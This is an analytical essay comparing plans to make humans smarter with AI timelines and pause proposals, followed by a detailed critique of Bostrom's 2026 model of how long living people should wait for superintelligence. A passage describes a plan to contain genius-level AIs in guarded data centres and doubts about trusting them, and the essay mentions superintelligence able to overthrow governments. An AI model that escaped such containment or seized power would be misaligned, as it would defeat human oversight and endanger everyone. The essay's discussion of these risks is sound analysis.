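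Millidge is right that people cannot inspect one another's motives, but they never could, and societies survive partly because no one person is much more powerful than all the others together. So it matters how much smarter the enhanced people would be than everyone else. A large population with IQs of 300 could probably do as it liked. Yudkowsky and Soares want to raise people slowly to a level only modestly above the smartest today, and such people would still need everyone else's cooperation. Benson-Tilsen's goal of an IQ of 205 is harder to judge because no one that intelligent has ever lived.

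### Power for a few

Yudkowsky and Soares call it reasonable to fear that a team designing a superintelligence could give itself control over everyone. They would start with people who are visibly altruistic and put them in an institution that rewards good behaviour. That might work with adults, but a child selected as an embryo has no record of altruism and may grow up to choose a career in music over one in AI safety.

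Benson-Tilsen assumes that enhancement would be open to everyone, because he thinks restricting it to good people is impractical and ethically fraught. Wide access would help the majority monitor anyone who misused their abilities, but the first enhanced people would have a head start. In January 2026 he collected the arguments against his own position in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, where he worries that an early group might become a close community, make the same mistakes, and persuade a trusting public to let it build AI.

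Enhancing only a small, chosen team would concentrate power but might keep the team's talent away from AI companies. Open access to enhancement would spread power more widely, but AI companies could then recruit as many enhanced people as they could afford. Nobody has proposed a way to avoid both problems.

### Would smarter people build AI sooner?

Benson-Tilsen takes this objection seriously. He distinguishes large training runs from theoretical research that people can do on ordinary computers. Money and status attract clever people to training runs, but the runs use so much electricity and so many chips that governments can find them. Theoretical research depends more on difficult new ideas, so smarter people would speed it up more, and it is much harder to detect or ban.

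Safety research might gain less from smarter people than AI development would. Safety researchers have no superintelligence to test their ideas on, and their work takes patience and humility as well as a high IQ. The work is also harder to divide among many people, because each must first understand why earlier ideas failed. Benson-Tilsen expects moderately clever people to help AI development more than AI safety, and thinks safety needs extremely clever people. If he is right, choosing among five embryos for a gain of about 5 IQ points could be worse for AI safety than doing nothing, though the effect would be tiny because so few children would be involved.

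He replies that smarter AI researchers would understand they were building something that could kill them, and would stop. Others, he says, would find it harder to carry on if plainly smarter people kept telling them not to. The record so far is discouraging, because understanding the danger does not make people stop if they think their rivals will continue. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a statement that AI poses a risk of extinction, and all three companies have gone on building it.

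A commenter on the same essay says that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145 and almost none of them work on the danger from AI. Another commenter thinks the number is much too high because it applies rich countries' test results to the whole world. Even if the right number is one million, it is hard to see why a few thousand more such people would behave differently.

Benson-Tilsen's plan depends on enhancing many people. In a later essay he accepts that wisdom and sanity are probably harder to raise than IQ, and hopes that some enhanced people will have them by chance. If one person in a thousand has the right temperament, 10,000 enhanced people would include about ten.

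An AI ban would only partly address the objection. Governments could stop large training runs, but enhanced theorists might keep finding ways to build powerful AI with less computing power, until the ban became impossible to enforce. So smarter people would help a ban last only if nearly all the best of them supported it.

### An embryo chosen in 2027

A child from an embryo chosen in 2027 would start research around 2052, at about 25. Von Neumann was doing important mathematics by about 20, so an exceptional child might start a few years earlier. But selecting embryos with today's genetic scores would add only about 5 IQ points, so this child would probably not be one of the people the plan needs.

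Those people would take longer to arrive. A comment below Benson-Tilsen's January essay suggests that researchers with $200 million to $1 billion could have a powerful genetic method in 5 to 10 years. The first people it produced would start work between about 2056 and 2061. Millidge allows 15 to 30 years for the technology and at least 20 for the children to grow up, which gives a date of about 2060 to 2075.

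Most recent AI forecasts are much earlier. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match or exceed the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly by 2027. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports the views of two forecasters. Daniel Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a one in three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down.

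The table shows how many years people would have to delay AI for enhanced researchers just to begin work. Its last three columns use the dates from Kokotajlo, Patel and Erdil. Erdil's date is for full automation, which is not quite the same as superintelligence.

| Enhanced people | Start of work | If AI is due in 2027 | If due in 2030 | If due in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo chosen in 2027 with today's scores | 2052 | 25 years | 22 years | 12 years |
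| Powerful genetic method ready in 5 to 10 years | 2056–2061 | 29–34 years | 26–31 years | 16–21 years |
| Millidge's estimate | 2060–2075 | 33–48 years | 30–45 years | 20–35 years |

The delay would have to be even longer for the enhanced researchers to finish. Yudkowsky and Soares want many of them to have years or decades to work on the problem. The two say that their plan cannot run alongside AI development and that the AI companies have to shut down first.

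### Is it worth starting anyway?

In August 2026, Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* answered people who think it is too late. He concedes that embryo methods are almost useless if AI arrives within 15 years, but thinks few people should be more than 80% sure that it will. He argues that today's AI mostly reproduces skills people have already demonstrated, and is still much worse than people at forming good new concepts. That autumn, AI proofs of famous open problems weakened this argument. Patel, who had been watching AI's progress in fields where answers can be checked, moved his forecast years earlier.

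Benson-Tilsen also has a calculation that shows why enhancement could matter even if AI is probably coming soon. Suppose that there is a 5% chance each year that a fatal AI will arrive, and that enhanced people would end the danger once they were ready. The chance of surviving for *n* years is 0.95^*n*. Having enhanced people ready in 40 years instead of 50 therefore raises humanity's chance of surviving by

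0.95^40 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.129 − 0.077 ≈ 5 percentage points

With a 10% chance each year, the improvement is about one point. In the 5% example, the median wait for AI is just under 14 years, close to Erdil's date of 2040, and there would be a little over a one in four chance that AI had still not arrived when the child from 2027 started work.

The calculation fits Erdil's view better than that of Patel, who expects most of the danger to come very soon. Suppose instead that AI has an 80% chance of arriving within ten years and, if it does not, a 2% chance each year after that. Having enhanced people ready in 40 years instead of 50 then raises the chance of survival by about two percentage points. If the chance of AI within ten years is 95%, the gain is half a point. These figures hold only if the AI would certainly kill everyone and enhanced people would certainly prevent it. If both were only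 50% likely, the two-point gain would shrink to half a point.

Even half a percentage point is about 41 million lives at today's population, so the calculation is a fair reason to spend some money on enhancement. Benson-Tilsen adds that the field is badly neglected, and asks whether a newcomer would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety or the third working to speed up enhancement. But the calculation does not show that enhancement is the best use of the money, because a donor could instead pay for work that makes a pause more likely or longer. By Benson-Tilsen's reasoning, an extra year of pause is worth as much as having enhanced people ready a year sooner.

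In *New cause area*, a post from March 2026, Benson-Tilsen calls a pause the top priority but says that people also need a plan for the time it gives them. Without one, he suggests, they are like sailors who bail out a leaking boat without mending the hull. One reader of the post preferred to make AI safe first and then use it to develop enhancement faster and more safely. This is the old case for putting AI first, and Benson-Tilsen rejects it because he doubts that people of present ability can make AI safe.

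### How long could a pause last?

Kokotajlo's organization, the AI Futures Project, published a plan in July 2026 that also includes a long delay but uses it differently. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says the plan would have the United States and China track down nearly all advanced chips and inspect each other's data centres. They would let AI reach the level of the best human geniuses in the mid-2030s and then pause its development. Large numbers of these AIs, confined to guarded data centres, would work on making a superintelligence safe.

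The planners want to finish within a decade or two, because they doubt that such an agreement could last much longer:

- Treaties break down. The nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years.
- Each country might hide about 1.5% of its chips, and could build a dangerous AI with them in somewhat more than ten years.
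- Chips and software keep improving, so eventually a university's computers would be enough.
- Nuclear war, engineered diseases and other dangers continue in the meantime.

If they are right, almost none of the delays in the table would be possible. A child chosen in 2027 could start work before a 20-year agreement collapsed if AI were otherwise due in 2040, but not if it were due in 2030. The more powerful genetic methods would usually be too late even if AI were due in 2040.

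The AI Futures Project's plan also has a serious weakness, because it relies on AIs that may not be trustworthy. The organization expects guards, inspections and other AIs to contain these AIs while they are no cleverer than the best humans. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that nobody could tell whether the AIs' solution was safe. Human geniuses would be easier to trust, but the AIs might be available twenty years sooner.

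### Enhancing adults

A method that worked on adults would avoid most of the wait. It could also be used first on researchers who already understand AI safety and have shown good character. If gene editing in the adult brain reached Benson-Tilsen's best case, a gain of 2 to 3 standard deviations, it would raise a researcher's IQ from 145 to between 175 and 190.

Benson-Tilsen says he would probably join a project to make adults smarter if it were on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Without one, he expects adult methods to take decades. Geneticists can learn which variants matter by studying living people, but nobody has comparable data on ways to improve an adult brain. Researchers would have to try something on a volunteer, wait perhaps a year, measure the result and start again. Animal tests could show whether a treatment was safe but not whether it would help a person do philosophy.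 Adult brains have also lost much of the flexibility of childhood, and the skull and blood-brain barrier keep treatments out.

Engineers would need two tenfold increases to take brain implants from 10,000 connections to a million. If each increase took five years (an invented figure), they could test the result in about 2036, and they might find that it did not help. The test would still come 20 years before the first people born through a powerful genetic method started work.

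Putting smarter humans first requires either a pause of several decades or a successful method for adults. Genetic methods are more likely to produce very clever people eventually, but a donor who thinks AI is close should prefer adult methods, because they are more likely to fit within a pause that governments could keep up.

### Rejecting both

Some people want neither superintelligence nor much smarter humans. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* (2022), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that keeping humanity human matters as much as avoiding extinction. A future passes his "Shakespeare Test" if its people can still appreciate Shakespeare and see their own lives in the plays. Hoel accepts cures for genetic diseases and healthy lives of more than a hundred years, and thinks even people who had eliminated death might pass. He rejects gene-edited superhumans,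 AI successors and linked minds.

Hoel bases part of his case against edited children on a formula from evolutionary biology. A gene for altruism can spread if *rb* > *c*, where *c* is what the altruist loses, *b* is what others gain and *r* is how closely the altruist is related to them. Some biologists add a term for the benefit to the whole group, which makes the condition *rb* + *B*e > *c*. Hoel fears that parents who design their own children will ignore the group's benefit and choose intelligence over empathy, or athletic ability over courage. He fears these children would be brilliant and selfish, and would look down on everyone else.

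The formula describes which genes spread through natural selection, but parents can choose differently. They have to live with the child, and many would want a kind one. But companies can sell a score for IQ more easily than one for kindness, since kindness is much harder to measure. One reader doubted that enhanced people would be so contemptuous, since members of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, do not call everyone else subhuman. Hoel's test also gives no reason to object to a gain of 5 points, and it would be odd if cleverer people were worse at understanding Shakespeare.

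Hoel's objection to linked minds is more troubling for Yudkowsky's proposal to link 64 people. When surgeons cut the main connection between the two halves of a patient's brain, the patient sometimes behaves as if they had two separate streams of consciousness. Hoel infers that connecting two people's brains closely enough might merge their streams of consciousness into one. If so, the 64 volunteers might not survive as separate people, and they could not safely find out in advance how much connection would be too much.

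Hoel rejects AI successors because they might behave intelligently without being conscious, so a universe full of them could contain no experience. He prefers a human future, even though he accepts that it would still include racism and wars. Another reader replied that human nature is itself the danger, because people care more about a small inconvenience today than a catastrophe tomorrow, and suggested editing out that tendency.

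Hoel's preferred future requires people to stop superintelligence permanently, and he suggests they organize against it as if humanity were a trade union. Supporters of enhancement need a pause of only decades, so the reasons to doubt that a pause can last are an even stronger objection to his position than to theirs.

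## 2026: Bostrom's case for reaching superintelligence within living people's lifetimes

Many of the people who agreed to a pause of several decades would die before it ended. In a working paper from early 2026, Bostrom calculates how long people alive today should want to wait for superintelligence, counting only what happens to them. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that everyone dies if anyone builds a superintelligence, and Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He compares building it to risky surgery for an illness that will otherwise kill the patient.

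In 2003 Bostrom argued that on an impersonal view, a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction justifies a very long delay. The new paper leaves that view for future work. When critics objected, he said he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thought its implications were worth working out.

### Forty years or 1,400

The simplest version compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. Suppose a launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once and otherwise goes well. A person who can expect 40 more years without superintelligence, and 1,400 with a safe one, will live longer on average with the launch if

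(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

Dividing both sides by 1,400 gives 1 − *x* > 0.029, so the launch raises life expectancy if the chance of catastrophe is below about 97%.

The 40-year figure is roughly world life expectancy (73) minus the age of a typical living person (a little over 30). The 1,400-year figure assumes that a safe superintelligence would keep everybody as healthy as a 20-year-old. In rich countries, about one in 1,400 healthy people that age dies each year, so someone who always faced that risk would live 1,400 years on average.

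Nearly all of the 97% comes from the assumption that ageing ends. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 more years instead of 40, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. It would be 67% if life afterwards were also twice as good.

### How long to wait for safer AI

Launching now and never launching are not the only choices, because people can wait while researchers make AI safer. Bostrom assumes that the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed percentage each year and that people keep dying at today's rate until the launch. The wait that gives the longest life on average is then

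best wait = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m* + *r*) / (*m* − *n*)]

Here *p* is the risk if the launch happened today, *m* is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *n* is the yearly death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* is how fast the risk falls. If the risk falls 10% a year, *r* is 0.105. If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, launching at once is best.

Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting one year lowers it by 5 percentage points, and only about 2.5% of people die in the meantime, so the wait is worthwhile. Each further year lowers the risk by less. After 9.4 years the risk is about 19%, and another year would lower it by slightly less than 2 points, which no longer makes up for the deaths. Waiting 9.4 years raises average life expectancy from 700 years to about 910.

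| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

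These are Bostrom's figures, except for the 31.4 years. The paper prints 14.3, but a commenter pointed out that this was a mistake, and the formula confirms it.

The best wait is short when safety research goes very fast, because the work is soon done, and also when it hardly advances, because people would die waiting for very little. It is long when the risk is very high and falls slowly, which is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares believe about AI. With a risk of 99% falling by 1% a year, the best wait is 35.5 years, and if the risk never falls, it is best never to launch. On those figures, even someone who cared only about living people would want a pause of decades, so much of Bostrom's disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is about how dangerous AI is.

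### Impatience, better lives and caution

In the basic model, a year of life in the distant future is worth as much as next year. Many people care less about distant years, so Bostrom also tried reducing the value of future years by 3% for each year of delay. In the simplest comparison, the 1,400 years then count for about 33 and the 40 years for about 18, and the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%.

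He then supposed that life after a successful launch would be twice as good, which makes waiting less attractive. Last, he allowed for caution about risking one's life by making each extra year worth a little less than the one before. The table shows the best waiting time as he adds each change to the previous ones, and the risk that remains at launch in the final version.

| Risk now, and its yearly fall | Years of life only | With discounting | Life also twice as good | With caution | Risk at launch |
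|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, falling 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | No wait | 1.1 years | 17.9% |
| 50%, falling 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years | 20.6% |
| 80%, falling 10% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years | 21.4% |
| 50%, falling 1% | No wait | 29.1 years | No wait | 4.4 years | 47.9% |
| 80%, falling 1% | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years | 31.7 years | 58.1% |

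These choices change the answer by a few years when safety research is fairly quick but can change it by decades when it is slow, so any single figure in the bottom rows is not very reliable. The last column is the most alarming, since even the cautious version carries about a one in five chance that everyone dies.

The caution is also mild. Bostrom based its level on studies of how people value length of life. Leaving discounting aside, a person this cautious would refuse a coin flip between dying now and living twice as long but accept one between dying now and living three times as long, though many people would probably refuse both.

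### The old and the young

Bostrom converted a life expectancy of 40 years into a constant death rate of one in 40, or 2.5% a year. Only about 0.8% of people actually die each year, because most are young enough to have decades left to live. His model therefore makes a short wait look about three times as deadly as it would be.

Replacing 2.5% with 1%, to allow for the population growing older during the wait, makes the best wait in the basic model much longer. For a risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, it increases from 8 months to almost 9 years. For a risk of 50%, it increases from 9 years to 17, and the risk at launch drops from 19% to 8%. Most people now alive would still live to see the launch, so his main conclusion still holds, but the case for launching immediately is much weaker.

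The best date also depends on a person's age. The next table again starts with a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year. It counts only years of life and uses death rates that double with every eight years of age.

| Age now | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 24 years | 4% |
| 50 | About 15 years | 10% |
| 60 | About 11 years | 16% |
| 70 | About 7 years | 25% |

If each thinks only of their own survival, a woman of 60 should therefore want a launch date about 13 years earlier than a man of 30 should. Bostrom notes this kind of conflict, and adds that people who are sick, poor or miserable should also want an earlier date, since they have less to lose. If society gives extra weight to the worst off, as many people think it should, the best date overall is earlier.

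That step assumes that old people count as badly off. Bostrom rejects the alternative view that they are lucky to have lived so long. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30, and a single dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. The younger child does not seem to have a better claim to it. Others think that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more. That view would favour a later launch, but Bostrom suspects that it comes from how unpleasant old age is now. When researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year of life they would give up for excellent health, more than two thirds said a month at most.

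### Move quickly, then pause

Bostrom advises developers to move quickly until they have a system capable enough to become a superintelligence, and then be ready to pause before they use it at full scale. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks safety researchers will learn fastest at that point, because they can study the real system instead of weaker ones and use it to help with the research.

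In one version of the model, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three or four months after the system exists, then at 25% for a year, and more slowly after that. A pause of 1.3 years cuts the risk almost in half, which would take six years at the earlier rate of 10% a year. For a system five years away, the best pause is under four months if the risk today is 20%, 1.3 years if it is 50%, and three years if it is 80%.

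Using safety tests to decide when to launch can work better than setting a date in advance. Bostrom assumes that developers do not know how dangerous their system is, and that it fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk. In the scenario with five years to go, testing doubles the average pause from 1.5 years to 3 and lowers the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. In some other scenarios it shortens the pause, because good results let developers launch sooner. He adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

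The advice to hurry at first is harder to defend than the advice to pause. In the same example, the risk is 50% today and the system is five years away. If developers take the five years and then pause for 1.3 years, the risk falls to about 15%. If they could build the system immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, it would be 26%. With Bostrom's death rate, a person has about a 72% chance of living through either plan. With the more realistic rate of 1% a year, the chance is 79% under the slower plan and 73% under the faster one. If developers hurry and their rivals then make a pause impossible, the risk is still 50%.

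Bostrom would like the leading developer to use up its lead over competitors on safety, but he estimates that current leads are a few months. A longer pause would need government involvement, and he lists many ways it could go wrong. Work might move to secret or military projects, or chips and software might keep improving so that AI leaps ahead when the pause ends. A temporary ban could also become permanent, which he compares to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. If the people in charge are never very old or sick, each group may prefer to leave the launch to the next.

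### Longer lives make waiting less costly

People have less reason to hurry towards superintelligence if they can live longer without it. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment, expected within five years, that would cut age-related decline by 90%. It might then be best to launch superintelligence 50 years from now, when AI would be far safer. People would face today's death rate for 5 years and a tenth of it for the other 45, which is as dangerous as waiting 9.5 years at today's rate.

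The table below applies his basic formula to people with different numbers of years left. As before, the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. The last column gives the chance that an average person survives both the wait and the launch.

| Years left without superintelligence | Best wait | Risk at launch | Chance of coming through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 9.4 years | 18.6% | 64% |
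| 80 | 15.3 years | 10.0% | 74% |
| 115 | 18.7 years | 7.0% | 79% |
| 400 | 32.3 years | 1.7% | 91% |

A drug that halved everyone's risk of death would have this effect even though it would add only about eight years to the average life, because it would halve the number of people who die during a wait. With the more realistic death rate of 1% a year, it would lengthen the best wait from about 17 years to 24 and cut the risk at launch from 8% to 4%. No such drug exists yet, and one would help only if it reached most people well before the wait ended.

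If people over 60 have nothing else to hope for, they have a strong interest in an early and dangerous launch of superintelligence. Funding treatments that work without it could make them more patient, which would make the whole world safer. This is a good reason not to put off ageing research until a superintelligence can do it. In a reply to readers, Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to lengthen the best timeline. He said the same of cryonics, the freezing of people who have died in the hope that later medicine can revive them, though very few people choose it.

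Bostrom does not expect longevity medicine to succeed soon, and he gives it only a few paragraphs and tables. One reader complained that he modelled safety research in great detail but never estimated the chance of slowing ageing without superintelligence. The complaint is fair, because slower ageing is one of the few things that could change his answer by decades. In one of his scenarios, the capable system already exists, the initial risk is 80% and safety research soon slows down. The best pause in that scenario is 6.3 years at ordinary death rates. If people stopped ageing, it would be 18 years, or 34 for someone who discounts the future by only 1.5% a year.

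Making people smarter affects the calculation differently, by speeding up safety research. If launching now carried a 50% risk and smarter researchers reduced it by 15% a year instead of 10%, the best time to launch would be after 8.3 years instead of 9.4, and the risk by then would be 13% instead of 19%. But children selected as embryos would grow up after most of these waits had ended. Suppose that enhanced researchers will be ready in 30 years and will reduce the risk to 30%, and that nothing else makes AI safer. At Bostrom's death rate, living people should wait for them only if the risk of launching now is above 65%. With a death rate of 1%, the threshold would be 46%.

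### Amodei's forecasts for medicine

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicted in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. He thought this might double the human lifespan to about 150. In early 2026 he discussed the risks at length in a second essay. According to Häggström, Amodei expected what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" perhaps as soon as late 2026, but maybe a few years later.

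The 5 to 10 years start only once such AI exists, so the medical forecast has not failed yet. If the AI arrived in 2027, the results would be due between 2032 and 2037.

If he is right, the forecast is a reason to want very capable AI soon. It can also support waiting, because AI that can do a century of biology in a decade might do it while still contained, before anyone deploys a superintelligence. An average person would then have about 115 years left instead of 40, and the best wait in the table above would double, from 9.4 years to 18.7. Bostrom accepts that specialized AI could bring such a breakthrough before full deployment, but he doubts that death rates would fall quickly, because treatments have to go through trials and then reach billions of people. So he thinks a pause should come as late as possible, when AI can already help with medicine.

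### Everyone probably dying, or most people certainly dying

Bostrom notes in a footnote that the risk in his formulas can also stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. A reader pointed out that, in the simplest model, this makes a 97% chance that everyone dies exactly as good as killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the guaranteed killing monstrous, but the gamble is arguably worse, because the guaranteed killing would leave about 250 million survivors who could have descendants.

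Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that it leaves out fairness and caution. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers are the same. If the deaths were certain, the outcome would also be very unequal, because a few people would get enormously long lives and the rest would get nothing.

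These are good answers about the 97% figure, but they are less convincing for the later models, under which a risk of about 20% is still acceptable in many cases. A fifth of the world's population is 1.6 billion people, and nobody would kill that many to give the others longer lives. A shared risk is fairer than a massacre, but the reader's second point does not depend on fairness, because extinction, unlike a massacre, would leave no survivors.

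### Children and later generations

Several critics said that ordinary people care about their children's happiness and humanity's survival, not just their own years of good life. Bostrom replied that concern for children is a reason to launch superintelligence later, but that people also love their parents, who need it sooner, so the two roughly cancel out. That may be right for living relatives, but it does not apply to grandchildren not yet born or to the wish that humanity survive.

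Even a little concern for later generations changes the result. A commenter on Bostrom's paper rebuilt the basic model and calculated what would happen if people gave up 10% of their own life expectancy for everyone who might live after them. With an extinction risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait rose from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to about 1,008, and the risk of extinction fell from 19% to about 6%. This seems a very reasonable sacrifice, and it is the best reason not to follow the model when its best launch date is immediate.

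How much people care about later generations is unclear. Another commenter cited research by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, which found that people did not think extinction was uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way. Bostrom said that governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than about everyone who might ever live. Both points suggest that most people are not devoted to the distant future. But people can care far more about themselves than about their descendants and still think that humanity's survival is worth giving up 112 years out of 1,120.

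### Who gets to decide

Häggström's strongest objection is that the paper does not mention consent. He thinks ordinary people, asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, would find the question crazy rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He considers it an especially dangerous kind of paternalism to launch superintelligence anyway on the grounds that people are confused about what they really want. He wants the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, but not of everyone, since requiring unanimity would amount to a ban.

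When another critic made a similar point about the surgery comparison, Bostrom answered that a patient makes the final decision but can still use an analysis of the risks, and that the same is true for whoever ought to decide about AI. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation. The comparison still fails in one respect, because nobody could refuse a superintelligence the way a patient can refuse an operation. Deciding not to build one also affects people who never agreed to that decision, including those who will die of old age. But most people think killing someone is worse than failing to save them, so those who want to launch a superintelligence have the greater need for consent.

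Häggström also thinks the paper's narrow scope gives Bostrom an excuse. If anyone attacks the advice as reckless, Bostrom can say he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström worries that people like Amodei will read the paper as encouragement to go faster. Bostrom conceded that people may well quote it loosely. The paper states that it supports no particular policy, but it ends with a slogan about how fast to go, which readers will remember.

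### If the long lives never come

All these results assume that a superintelligence that spares humanity will also give everyone a very long life. Extending life might be harder than that, or the owners of the AI might not share the treatments. Suppose a person has only a one in ten chance of getting the 1,400 years and otherwise lives the usual 40. The average after a safe launch is then 176 years, and in the simplest model a 77% risk of death is still acceptable. With a chance of one in a hundred, the average is about 54 years and the highest acceptable risk is 25%. The argument therefore still holds when there is considerable doubt about the treatments, but mainly because 1,400 is such a large number, and people who care less about distant years will find it much less persuasive.

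Some readers feared that a few people controlling an obedient superintelligence could keep everyone else in servitude indefinitely. They considered this worse than an early death, and long lives would prolong the suffering. Bostrom's models leave out this possibility, because the worst outcome in them is that everyone dies at the launch. Anyone who thinks such servitude is likely has a reason to wait that better medicine would not remove, and would want to know who will control the superintelligence before agreeing to any date.
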